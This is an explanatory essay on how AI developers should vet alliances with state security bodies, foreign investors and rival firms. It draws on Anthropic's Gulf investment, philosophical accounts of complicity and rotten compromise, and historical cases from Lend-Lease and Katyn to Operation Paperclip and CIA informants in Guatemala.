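# Vetting alliances between AI developers and state security partners or rival firms

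## The choice facing developers, and the ethics of helping a wrongdoer

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Armies and intelligence agencies want to use those models, and foreign governments want to own shares in the companies. Developers may also need to work with rivals, because no single company can deal alone with some of the dangers that all of them describe. A developer may strongly object to the conduct of any of these partners. Partner vetting means checking who a prospective partner is, what it has done, what it wants and whom it answers to before agreeing to work with it. It also raises the old ethical question of when it is acceptable to help wrongdoers or take their money.

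In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and conceded that this would enrich "dictators". WIRED obtained the message, which *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates to 20 July. Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, his reason was that he estimated the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more, and thought it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without it.

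### The Gulf money

This was a change of policy. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*), and Amodei had argued in an essay that year that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In the memo he tried to keep part of the old position by limiting what the investors would get. Their stakes would be "purely financial", with no hold over the company. Anthropic would build no data centres in the Gulf, because he thought it dangerous to put key AI hardware in the hands of authoritarian governments. *So Much for Ethical AI* (Tangermann) quotes him calling sales of Claude, Anthropic's model, to customers in the region a "pure positive", provided that the data centres stayed elsewhere and Anthropic enforced its acceptable use policy.

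Amodei acknowledged that an investor who might join the next round has "some soft power" even without contractual rights, and he worried that the largest investments might require further concessions. He also blamed Anthropic's situation on a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain by getting closer to Gulf governments. He would have preferred a common policy across the industry, but there was none, so Anthropic had to choose alone.

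Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a significant investor in its $13 billion round of September 2025. In the $30 billion round of February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed QIA again and named MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, as a co-lead. Both also took part in the $65 billion round of May 2026. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign fund and a co-lead of that round, lists MGX among the significant investors, and Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA took part. MGX bought more shares when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026.

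MGX also invested in OpenAI in 2025, in a round that valued the company at $300 billion (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). OpenAI (2026) named MGX as a co-lead of the $122 billion round that it closed on 31 March 2026. In May 2025, OpenAI also announced Stargate UAE, a data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, a step that Amodei said Anthropic would not take.

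The Abu Dhabi AI group G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala launched the investment fund MGX in 2024. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser, so a developer negotiating investment with MGX is also dealing with the official who runs a foreign state's security policy.

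*Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026, the company published a policy paper urging the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Biddle points out that the paper leaves out Abu Dhabi, a repressive monarchy that owns part of the company. He slightly overstates Anthropic's silence, since the company had named the Abu Dhabi investor MGX in its own funding announcement three months earlier, but his charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. If authoritarian states are dangerous because of what they do with power, Anthropic needs to justify making one of them richer.

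Amodei argued that Anthropic needed the money, which the public figures only partly support. Shortly before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. If that was the final size, it was less than 4% of the $30 billion raised, and Anthropic could probably have found it elsewhere. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports, citing an MGX spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg, that MGX's stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion by 19 November 2026. MGX must therefore have invested more at other times, or much earlier. Setting aside the principle that Amodei doubted has let a state-backed fund whose chairman is a security chief gain that much from Anthropic's success.

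The evidence on control favours Anthropic. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held by a company whose members are initially the seven co-founders. Gulf shareholders cannot outvote that share on those matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. Amodei worried about the soft power investors gain when a company hopes for more of their money, but a listed company can also raise money elsewhere.

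### Partners, and what passes between them

The risk of a partnership depends on what each party gives the other. Most of the partnerships that trouble developers involve something other than an investor's exchange of money for a return.

A military customer may use a developer's models for planning, logistics or choosing targets, and the main concern is that it will use them to do wrong. An intelligence agency may also use the models, but it works in secret, so the developer is far less likely to learn what it did with them. An agency can also tell a developer about foreign attempts to steal its models, which the developer would struggle to discover by itself. Foreign states can be customers, hosts for data centres or investors, and are sometimes all three.

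Two rival developers might share information about a dangerous capability or an attack on their systems. They might also agree on mutual restraint, for example by promising not to release a certain kind of model until both have tested it. The partner may do wrong by breaking the agreement or using shared information to get ahead, and the agreement itself may harm customers if it amounts to a cartel. Personal distrust makes cooperation harder. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute that followed Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms had worsened relations between Anthropic and OpenAI and between their chief executives.

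All of these relationships confer legitimacy, though this is usually not written into the contract. A government that employs a developer known for caution can point to that developer when critics attack its programme. An authoritarian investor gains standing from being listed alongside well-known banks and pension funds. The developer gains too, since work for a democratic government makes it look trustworthy to other buyers. Legitimacy is also hard to take back, because even if a company switches off its model, its partner has already benefited from the company's name.

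### Complicity

Complicity means knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Chiara Lepora, a physician who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin wrote the fullest recent account of it, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where aid agencies fed and treated refugees while the organisers of the genocide controlled the camps and took a share of the supplies. The agencies knew they were helping killers, although they did not want to.

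Lepora and Goodin separate the principal, who commits the wrong, from the accomplice, who adds something to it. They also set complicity apart from mere consorting, which is keeping company with a wrongdoer without adding to what he does. How much blame an accomplice bears depends on four factors:

- **Badness.** How serious is the principal's wrong?
- **Responsibility.** The principal answers for the wrong itself. The accomplice answers for its own act of helping, and does so more fully the more freely it acted and the more it knew.
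- **Contribution.** How much did the help matter? A contribution weighs more if the wrong depended on it, if it came close to the wrong in the chain of events, and if nobody could undo it afterwards.
- **Shared purpose.** Did the accomplice want what the principal wanted?

On their account, the first three factors are multiplied together, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds further blame, even if the help made little difference.

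Suppose a developer licenses a language model to an intelligence agency. The model translates, summarises and ranks intercepted messages so that analysts read the most suspicious ones first. Most of the work concerns a terrorist network, but one small unit also runs the model on journalists' messages to identify their sources, and the police arrest some of the people identified.

The harm is much worse if the people affected spend ten years in prison than if they spend a night in a cell. Nobody forced the developer to sign, so its responsibility depends on what it knew. Suppose it knows at first only that the agency wants help with "analysis", but renews the contract after a newspaper exposes the unit. From then on, it is helping knowingly. Ignorance is also a weak excuse for a developer that arranged never to find out.

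The developer's contribution is harder to judge. The unit could in principle have read the messages by hand, but a dozen analysts cannot read a million of them, so the model may have made the search feasible. The ranking is also more directly connected to the arrests than the translation is. The developer can cut the unit off if the model runs on the developer's servers, but not if the agency has a copy on its own closed network. The developer shared almost none of the unit's purpose, because it wanted the agency to catch terrorists. That would change if its engineers, at the unit's request, tuned the ranking to pick out people who talk to reporters.

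The developer's complicity grows from slight at signing to serious after renewal, even though the software is the same and the wording of the contract may be too. Vetting the alliance only once, before signing, would miss this increase.

Anthropic accepted Gulf investment freely and knew whom it was dealing with, so its responsibility is high. Its contribution to repression in Abu Dhabi is much harder to find, because the emirate's rulers have oil revenue with or without Anthropic shares, and a financial stake gives them no surveillance tool. The link is closer to consorting than to complicity, although profits go into the same treasury that pays for the police. Stargate UAE is a separate case because the state might one day use computing power located on its own territory.

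Lepora and Goodin conclude that complicity counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. A doctor in the camps could be complicit and still be right to stay, if enough patients would otherwise die. International criminal law uses a narrower idea of complicity. Roughly, a company or person aids a crime by knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on it. A developer whose conduct falls well short of that legal standard can still be morally to blame.

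### Bad compromises and rotten ones

If good results can outweigh complicity, a clever enough manager can justify nearly anything. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit sets a limit in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He thinks well of compromise in general and accepts that people sometimes have to make bad ones, in which one side exploits the other's weakness or gives up far too little. Such a deal may still be worth signing for the sake of peace. But Margalit argues that nobody may sign a rotten compromise, whatever it would gain. He defines this as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of systematic cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human beings.

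One of Margalit's examples is the bargain over slavery in the United States Constitution. It made the union possible, but he judges it rotten because it helped preserve an inhuman institution. His test mainly concerns what an agreement sets up or sustains, and much less the character of the other signatory. The Munich agreement of 1938 is an exception, where he finds the fault chiefly in the partner. He considers a pact with Hitler rotten whatever its terms, because Hitler rejected the idea that all people share a common humanity.

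Margalit was writing about states and political movements, so his theory has to be extended somewhat to cover a software contract. Still, it distinguishes in kind between cases that the four factors rank only by degree. A sale to an intelligence service with a mixed record may be a bad compromise. Building a system to register and detain a persecuted minority would be a rotten one, and the developer could not justify it with a generous safety budget. Selling shares to MGX belongs with the milder cases, because it does very little to keep Abu Dhabi's rulers in power.

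Margalit's prohibition is hard to apply to borderline cases. A government can treat most of its citizens decently and a minority with great cruelty, and its suppliers may see only the decent treatment. Because the prohibition is absolute, it matters a great deal where the line falls, and Margalit gives more help with slavery and Nazism than with a democracy that runs one secret prison. A developer can take from him the idea that it should refuse some alliances without weighing their benefits and harms, even if it uses a numerical rule for all the others.

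### The replacement argument

People who supply a partner they dislike often argue that refusing would achieve nothing, because another supplier would do the work, perhaps with less care. The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the best-known test case for this replacement argument in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart.

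George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, jobs are scarce, and his wife has to work to support them and their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

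For a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, it seems that George should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons programme moves more slowly than it would under his rival. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do, as distinct from what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life. Telling him to drop it because of what another chemist would do treats him as a channel for other people's projects. He would lose what Williams called his integrity.

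Consequentialists reply that the victims of the weapons have no reason to care about George's integrity. If his presence in the laboratory would save lives, then by refusing he puts his integrity ahead of those lives. A more careful consequentialist would also check the colleague's prediction. George may not slow the work at all, since a laboratory dismisses chemists who deliberately work slowly, and to stay on he would have to do the job properly or deceive his employer. He may also have stopped objecting to the work after five years there.

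Whether refusing a contract reduces harm depends on what a developer's rivals would do. Suppose a developer expects a contract to do 100 units of harm if it supplies the model itself, and sees a 90% chance that a rival will supply an equivalent if it refuses. If the rival is equally careful, expected harm after refusal is 90 units, so refusing prevents a tenth of the harm. If the rival is careless and would do 120 units of harm, the expected harm is 108 units, and refusing makes matters worse. Small changes in either estimate can reverse the result, and the developer making the estimates has a financial interest in accepting the contract.

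In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch. Each bandit takes a single bean from each bowl, too little for any villager to notice, but together they empty every bowl. If an act is wrong only when it makes a noticeable difference, none of the bandits has done wrong. Suppliers of AI models can fall into a related trap. If three companies each reason that the other two would take a contract, all three bid, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. Amodei's "race to the bottom" follows this pattern, which explains why he wanted the suppliers to hold a common line. Under such an agreement, a supplier that turned down a contract would not be replaced by another.

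The argument has some force for Gulf money. MGX bought into three rival developers, so a refusal by Anthropic would not have kept Abu Dhabi out of frontier AI. It would have cost MGX the gain on that one holding. Williams and the consequentialists still disagree about whether Anthropic should be the one to provide that gain, and the argument cannot settle this.

### Leverage

Anyone who stays with an objectionable partner to improve its conduct needs leverage. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company has leverage over a partner that does harm if it can get that partner to change its conduct. That ability can come from conditions in a contract, persuasion or a credible threat to leave.

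In the memo, Amodei used the word for the opposite relation, the hold that investors might gain over Anthropic. Both kinds of hold matter to a developer, and more of one tends to mean less of the other, because a company that depends on a partner's next payment will hesitate to threaten that partner.

The Guiding Principles require a company to avoid causing or contributing to abuses. They also require it to try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to them. This second duty covers the relationship with the intelligence agency in the example above. It covers the relationship with MGX much less clearly, since a shareholding does not connect Claude to anything the police do in Abu Dhabi.

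If the company has leverage over its partner, it should use it. If it has too little, it should seek more, for instance by offering the partner training or acting together with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing whether its departure would itself harm people. The Principles make some allowance for a crucial relationship, meaning one that provides something essential to the business and has no reasonable alternative. Amodei's argument about capital was in effect a claim of this kind. The allowance shrinks as the abuse gets worse, and a company that stays must be able to show that it keeps trying to reduce the harm, and must accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

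A developer usually has most of its leverage before it signs an agreement, when the partner does not yet have what it wants. Once a security agency has a copy of the model on its own network and staff who know how to run it, a threat to leave may hurt the developer more than the agency.

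## Allies of necessity in the 1940s: the Soviet Union and German rocket engineers

Britain and the United States probably had more leverage over Joseph Stalin in the summer of 1941 than at any later point in the war. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June and took about three million prisoners by the end of the year. Stalin urgently needed weapons, and only Britain and the United States could send them in quantity. Yet Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, promised help in a broadcast on the evening of the invasion, before he had settled any terms.

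### The bargain with Stalin

Churchill knew what kind of partner Stalin would be. He had opposed communism since the Russian Revolution. Stalin's police had shot hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens in 1937 and 1938, and from August 1939 Stalin had worked with Hitler, dividing Poland with him and selling him oil and grain. But if Germany beat the Soviet Union, Hitler could turn his whole army against Britain. On the eve of the German invasion of the Soviet Union, Churchill told his private secretary that if Hitler invaded Hell, he would find a kind word for the Devil in the House of Commons. The United States was not yet at war, but President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to keep the Red Army fighting because Americans might soon have to fight Germany themselves.

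The two leaders asked for little in return. Britain obtained a promise that neither side would make a separate peace. In July 1941, while Stalin's armies were collapsing, it also brokered an agreement between him and the Polish government in exile in London. Stalin released many of the Poles his police had imprisoned or deported and let them form an army, which was a large concession by his standards. More than 100,000 soldiers and civilians left through Iran the following year.

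Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt made the supplies conditional on how the Soviet Union treated people in its prisons or camps. American officials generally filled Soviet orders without the justification they demanded from Britain, and Soviet officers rarely let them see what became of the goods. As a result, there was almost no end-use monitoring, which means checking how a recipient uses goods after delivery.

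The American supplies came under Lend-Lease, a programme that equipped allies without charging them during the war. According to *Lease lend* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Soviet Union received about $11.3 billion of the $50.1 billion total, and Britain received $31.4 billion. Most deliveries to the Soviet Union (85%, according to the history website Not Even Past) came after the beginning of 1943, when the battle of Stalingrad was nearly over. The Soviet Union built most of its best tanks, guns and aircraft itself, but came to rely on Lend-Lease for transport and communications.

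Sources have long disagreed about how much this aid mattered. The American Historical Association's pamphlet *How Shall Lend-Lease Accounts Be Settled?* (1945), written before the Cold War, credited the equipment with helping the defenders of Stalingrad only "to some extent". The National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* holds that the aid made victory on that front possible. The timing favours a view between these two. The Red Army survived 1941 and 1942 mostly on its own resources, then advanced west much faster than it could have without American trucks.

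The Soviet contribution to the alliance is easier to measure. The museum estimates that the Red Army inflicted about 70% of German battle deaths, while the Soviet Union lost some 25 million people. Few partnerships with a tyrant can be defended so strongly on grounds of necessity. The Western Allies did not land in northern France until June 1944. If the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1942, they would have faced a far larger German army there and might not have managed to land at all.

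Avishai Margalit, the philosopher who forbids any agreement that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, accepts this defence. According to The National's *Let's not make a deal*, he thinks the West had no choice but to side with Stalin against Hitler. In Commonweal's account, he also holds that Hitler's regime attacked morality itself by excluding some human beings from moral concern altogether, while Stalin's was cruel but did not make that attack. Commonweal's reviewer finds the theory ambiguous here, and the distinction would have mattered little to a prisoner in a Soviet camp. The case for the alliance does not depend on that distinction, because the supplies helped defeat an army that was murdering civilians across Europe, and nobody had another way to defeat it.

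### Silence over Katyn

In April 1943, German radio announced the discovery of mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk, and correctly blamed the Soviet Union. Stalin's secret police had shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners at Katyn and other sites in the spring of 1940. When the Polish government in London asked the International Red Cross to investigate, Stalin accused the Poles of colluding with Hitler and broke off relations.

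British ministers tried to restrain the Poles. Maisky (1943), the Soviet ambassador in London, reported to Moscow that Churchill saw a need to "subdue" them and had given his information minister directives for the press. The wording is Maisky's, and he had reason to tell Moscow what it wanted to hear. He also reported a request from Churchill, who thought Stalin could ease the tension by letting soldiers' families and 40,000 Poles fit for combat leave the Soviet Union.

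Moscow wanted the Polish prime minister, Władysław Sikorski, to withdraw the Red Cross request personally and in public. Sikorski refused but suggested that the BBC could announce that the request had lapsed. The American ambassador to his government reported this to Washington in a telegram reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *1940 Katyn massacre revelations* (1943). On 4 May, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that he saw no need to discuss the immediate origins of the dispute. He also condemned the Germans' cynicism in using a story of mass murder to divide the Allies, according to Hansard (1943), the record of parliamentary debates.

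Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government, examined the evidence that Eden had avoided. His despatch of 24 May 1943, which Katyn Files reproduces, set out a strong circumstantial case against the Soviet Union. The prisoners' letters home had stopped in the spring of 1940, Soviet officials had never given the Poles a credible account of where the men had gone, and somebody had planted young conifers over the graves. O'Malley concluded that the Soviet Union was almost certainly guilty. He accepted that Britain might have to keep quiet in public, but warned his colleagues against deceiving themselves as well. He wrote that Britain had used its good name to cover up the massacre, as the murderers had used the conifers. Churchill sent Roosevelt a copy of the despatch and asked him to return it.

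Washington did more than stay silent. Early in 1944, the Soviet government took foreign correspondents to see the graves, and the American ambassador's daughter and an embassy secretary went with them. The ambassador forwarded their accounts in U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Investigation by Soviet Authorities of the Massacre of Polish Soldiers* (1944). Both visitors thought the Germans were probably responsible, but they had seen only what their hosts chose to show them, and Moscow admitted its own guilt in 1990.

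Defenders of the silence usually argue that nothing could bring the officers back, while an open accusation might have damaged the alliance at a bad moment. Relations were already poor. Eden (1943), in *Wartime relations*, had told his embassy in February that many Soviet citizens suspected Britain of not doing its share. Stalin was unlikely to leave a war being fought on his own soil, but British ministers could not be sure of that, and a great many people would have died if he had.

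This supports saying nothing while the war lasted. It gives much weaker support for the pressure on the Poles, who had asked only for an inquiry into the murder of their own officers, and none for treating the question of guilt as open for decades after the alliance had ended, as British governments did. Margalit's prohibition does not clearly cover Katyn, because it concerns agreements that sustain cruelty, and the silence sustained only a lie about killings that were already over.

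### The forced returns

By the time Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin met at Yalta in February 1945, the Western armies held many Soviet citizens and expected to find far more in Germany. These included prisoners of war, forced labourers and men who had joined German units, some to escape starvation in the camps. At Yalta, the British and the Americans each signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to return each other's liberated citizens. Neither agreement mentioned force, but the British cabinet had already decided in September 1944 to send Soviet citizens back, even against their will. The minister Lord Selborne had warned Churchill that many would be going to their deaths.

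More than two million people returned to the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1947, according to The New York Review of Books. Many wanted to go home, although the Review treats the whole movement as forced. Others resisted violently or killed themselves. In Austria in the early summer of 1945, British soldiers beat Cossacks who had served with the Germans and loaded them onto trucks and trains. Among them were émigrés who had left Russia a generation earlier and had never been Soviet citizens, so the Yalta agreement did not require their return. Soviet figures published in the 1990s suggest that more than half the returnees were allowed to go home, while others went to the army, labour battalions or camps.

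One of Margalit's two reasons for judging Yalta rotten is that it gave legitimacy to Stalin's rule over Eastern Europe. The New York Review's critic replies that the Western leaders could not have changed the outcome, because the Red Army already occupied Poland and was approaching Berlin. This reply is persuasive on territory, and The American Prospect agrees that the leaders had little choice. It traces much of the later bitterness to Roosevelt's unwillingness to admit what he had conceded.

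That defence does not work for the forced returns, Margalit's other charge, because the West held the people it returned. Margalit (2006) objects to the Munich agreement because of the partner, but to Yalta because of the terms. Anthony Eden, who had opposed Munich, pressed for the returns, and a decent motive cannot justify them if handing people over to persecution is wrong in itself.

Eden's motive deserves weight. The Red Army was overrunning German camps that held tens of thousands of British and American prisoners, and Stalin could have delayed their return or worse. The Americans also wanted his help against Japan. Historians who defend the policy rely mainly on these risks, which were real in February 1945. But most of the Western prisoners were home by that summer, and Japan surrendered in August. In December the United States narrowed its policy, mainly to men captured in German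 uniform, deserters and willing collaborators, but forced returns continued into 1947. This defence therefore covers the first few months at most. Even in those months, the Allies might have returned those who wanted to go and held the rest until their own men were safe.

### Separating the war from Stalin's crimes

Churchill and Roosevelt could have supplied the Red Army without forcibly returning anyone to the Soviet Union. The alliance lasted from 1941 to 1944 without an agreement on forced returns, and the returns did nothing to defeat Germany. A party can help an ally against a common enemy and still refuse to take part in the ally's crimes, though refusing may harm its interests, as Eden feared.

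American supplies meant for the war against Germany were also used for repression. In February 1944, Stalin's police deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush from the Caucasus to Central Asia, taking many of them away in American Lend-Lease trucks. The same kind of truck moved the Red Army through Poland, where it drove out the Germans and then kept a communist government in power. The Americans intended neither the deportations nor communist rule in Poland, and the police would have found other vehicles, so the American contribution was small on Lepora and Goodin's scale of complicity. The British contribution in Austria was far greater, because Stalin could not have reached the Cossacks there if British soldiers had not handed them over.

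So the separation is reliable when a party does the work itself, but not when it gives away general-purpose goods and never checks how they are used. A language model installed on a military network is more like the truck. Its supplier may sincerely intend it for use against a common enemy, but without monitoring or some technical limit, the customer decides what else to use it for.

### Operation Paperclip

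Churchill and Roosevelt never wrote down whom they would refuse to work with, but President Harry Truman did so for the German scientists and engineers whom the American armed forces began recruiting in 1945. The best known were Wernher von Braun and the team that had developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Concentration camp prisoners had assembled the missiles in tunnels at the Mittelwerk factory, near Nordhausen, and more people died building them than from their use as weapons. The recruitment programme, soon named Paperclip, was meant to use German expertise for the United States and keep it from the Soviet Union.

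An early attempt to vet the German rocket engineers was quite good. In June 1945, Second Lieutenant Walter Jessel, a German Jew who had emigrated before the war and joined the US Army, interrogated the rocket team in Bavaria. Brian Crim's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex*, published by Library of Social Science, recounts the episode. Jessel had orders to separate the technical staff from the "Nazi hangers-on". In his official report, he found few outright fanatics but no sense of guilt, and he described a group that would sell its weapon to whoever paid. He was harsher in his diary, where he called them all "unrepentant Nazis aware of their bargaining power". His superiors passed the report up the chain of command, but it changed nothing.

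In the summer of 1946, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told their commander in Europe that Washington was considering expanding the programme to 1,000 scientists at a time, with their families. Truman approved a larger programme that September, on condition that it exclude anyone who had been more than a nominal participant in the Nazi Party or had actively supported Nazism or militarism. Posts or honours earned purely through scientific ability did not disqualify a candidate. Officials soon reduced the rule to whether a candidate was an "ardent Nazi".

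The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), a body under the Joint Chiefs, ran the programme. It also compiled the dossiers on the recruits, as the National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)* explains. The State and Justice Departments had to approve the recruits' immigration, but they relied on what the JIOA sent them.

The JIOA's director, navy captain Bosquet Wev, thought the rule was obsolete. In March 1948, he told the State Department that continuing to treat Nazi affiliations as significant was "beating a dead Nazi horse", because communism was now the greater threat. A month later, he warned his superiors that delay might let the Russians get the scientists. Both letters appear in the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff memorandum for a presidential inquiry. Wev also argued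 that most of the scientists had joined Nazi organisations under pressure, which was probably true of many.

The JIOA had unfavourable dossiers changed by sending them back to the American military authorities in Germany, who returned versions without the damaging verdict. The journalist Linda Hunt uncovered the practice in the 1980s. In her book, reposted on a history blog as Exploring Real History's *Secret Agenda* (2017), she describes officers removing evidence of war crimes and ardent Nazism in defiance of Truman's order. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ignored Nazi Activities in Hiring Scientists, Article Says* (1985), an Associated Press report on her findings, notes that she gave no figure for how many Nazis entered on altered records, so the scale of the fraud remains unclear.

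Wev could also clear recruits himself. Hubertus Strughold had directed the German air force's institute of aviation medicine during the war. In 1947, an intelligence officer wrote that such a successful career under Hitler suggested Strughold fully agreed with Nazism. Colleagues called him indifferent to politics or opposed to the regime. The question needed a neutral judge, but Wev signed Strughold's security certificate in September 1948, six months after complaining to the State Department about immigration procedures.

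Counts of the recruits vary with the years and the people included. The Associated Press reported 765 scientists and other specialists for 1945 to 1955. Crim puts the number at about 1,500 up to 1962, nine in ten of whom stayed for good. The inquiry's staff counted at least 1,600 up to the early 1970s, including dependents.

The historian Michael Neufeld, von Braun's biographer, offers the best defence of the programme in his review of *Operation Paperclip* for The Space Review. He does not dispute that officers whitewashed records, but he points out that most of the recruits were engineers, that many had never belonged to the Nazi Party, the SA or the SS, and that critics pass over what they built. The team's achievements included the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon. Neufeld also asks whether the United States could sensibly have turned away expertise in fields such as nerve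 gas when the Soviet Union would obtain it anyway. This is the replacement argument again, and it holds only partly for rockets. The Soviet Union recruited other Germans from the V-2 programme and still put a satellite into orbit before the United States did.

Neufeld's argument for the hiring, even if correct, does not justify the forgery. If a man was valuable enough to justify an exception, the JIOA could have shown Truman the true file and asked for one. By altering the files, the JIOA took that decision away from him and may also have created a security risk. William Whalen, an army officer who helped to run the JIOA in the late 1950s, later pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. In *Secret Agenda*, Hunt asks whether Whalen blackmailed specialists with a past to hide, but does not claim to have proved it.

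### Arthur Rudolph

Arthur Rudolph was the V-2's chief production engineer. In April 1943, he recommended that the missile programme use camp labour like that he had seen at an aircraft factory, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Engineers*. He became technical head of production at the Mittelwerk. Engineers there were implicated in reporting prisoners to the SS as saboteurs, and the SS hanged some of those prisoners. About 20,000 prisoners died at the camp attached to the factory.

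The Rutherford Institute's commentary *Nazis in America*, which draws on Tom Bower's book *The Paperclip Conspiracy*, quotes Rudolph's file from before and after the JIOA took an interest in him. In 1945, an evaluator wrote "100% Nazi, dangerous type, security threat". In the later version, nothing indicated that he was a war criminal or an ardent Nazi. Yet in 1947 Rudolph had told an American investigator that he had watched a hanging at the factory. Part of the government had the facts, but he was still able to immigrate.

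Rudolph went on to manage the Saturn V programme. In 1984, after a Justice Department investigation, he gave up his American citizenship and moved to West Germany under an agreement that spared him a trial. JTA's *Rocket Engineer Admitted Nazi Crimes to Justice Department* reports the World Jewish Congress's claim that he had admitted to crimes against humanity in his interviews, but the department had not released the transcripts. West German prosecutors later investigated him and brought no charges, so no criminal court tested the evidence. After Rudolph tried to enter Canada in 1990, an immigration adjudicator weighed the evidence and found him inadmissible because of his role in forced labour at the Mittelwerk. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 1992.

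Paperclip suggests that vetting fails when the body that wants the partner controls the file. A developer has the same arrangement if the team that will earn a bonus on a contract also writes the report on the customer. But two outsiders also failed to stop the rocket team's recruitment. Jessel had no stake in the programme and reported frankly, and officers who wanted rockets overruled him. The Justice Department was supposed to be a check, but in 1949 its second-ranking official urged immigration officers to readmit Rudolph after a stay in Mexico, arguing that keeping him out would harm the national interest. *DOJ and the Nazis* (Harper's, 2010) quotes the memo. An independent file is therefore necessary but not enough. Whoever holds it also needs the authority to refuse, and must not answer to people who have already decided they need the partner.

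The officials who eventually pursued Rudolph worked for the Office of Special Investigations, which the Justice Department had set up in 1979 to find Nazi persecutors and which had no stake in rocket development. The office's own history, completed in 2006, concluded that the United States had become "in some small measure a safe haven for persecutors" (quoted in CBS News, *Gov't Allowed Nazi Criminals into U.S*). The department refused to release the history. According to the National Security Archive (2010), the private research group whose lawsuit forced its release in 2010, the department redacted dozens of pages, and former officials leaked the full text to the New York Times.

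## How the United States screens abusive security partners

For almost fifty years, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no detailed rule on foreign informants accused of murder or torture, and left its regional divisions to decide what to do about them. A scandal in Guatemala forced it to write one in the mid-1990s. At about the same time, Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont persuaded Congress to cut off American aid to foreign military and police units that had committed grave abuses. The CIA rule told officials to weigh an informant's crimes against his usefulness, while the Leahy law mostly disregards how useful a unit is.

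### The informants in Guatemala

Guatemalan soldiers murdered an American innkeeper, Michael DeVine, in June 1990, and in December the United States stopped its open military aid to the country. But the CIA kept paying Guatemalan intelligence units and informants inside the army, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Staff Told to Justify Missions in Latin America*. In March 1995, Representative Robert Torricelli accused one of those informants, Colonel Julio Roberto Alpirez, of involvement in the killings of DeVine and Efraín Bámaca, a guerrilla leader whose wife, Jennifer Harbury, was an American lawyer.

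President Bill Clinton asked for an investigation by the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small panel that advises the president on whether intelligence agencies obey the law. In its *Report on the Guatemala Review* (1996), the Board judged that the claim placing Alpirez at DeVine's death was inaccurate. It also rejected the allegation that the CIA had raised its payments to make up for the lost military aid. CIA funding for the Guatemalan services had fallen from about $3.5 million in 1989 to about $1 million in 1995.

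The Board also found that, since 1984, several informants had faced credible allegations of ordering, planning or taking part in assassinations, executions, torture or kidnapping while they worked for the CIA. The agency knew of many of these allegations at the time, but its headquarters responded to only a few. The CIA had a reliable report that one informant had been directly involved in an assassination, yet none of the officials the Board interviewed remembered him as a human rights problem. He stayed on the payroll until a review that began in September 1994.

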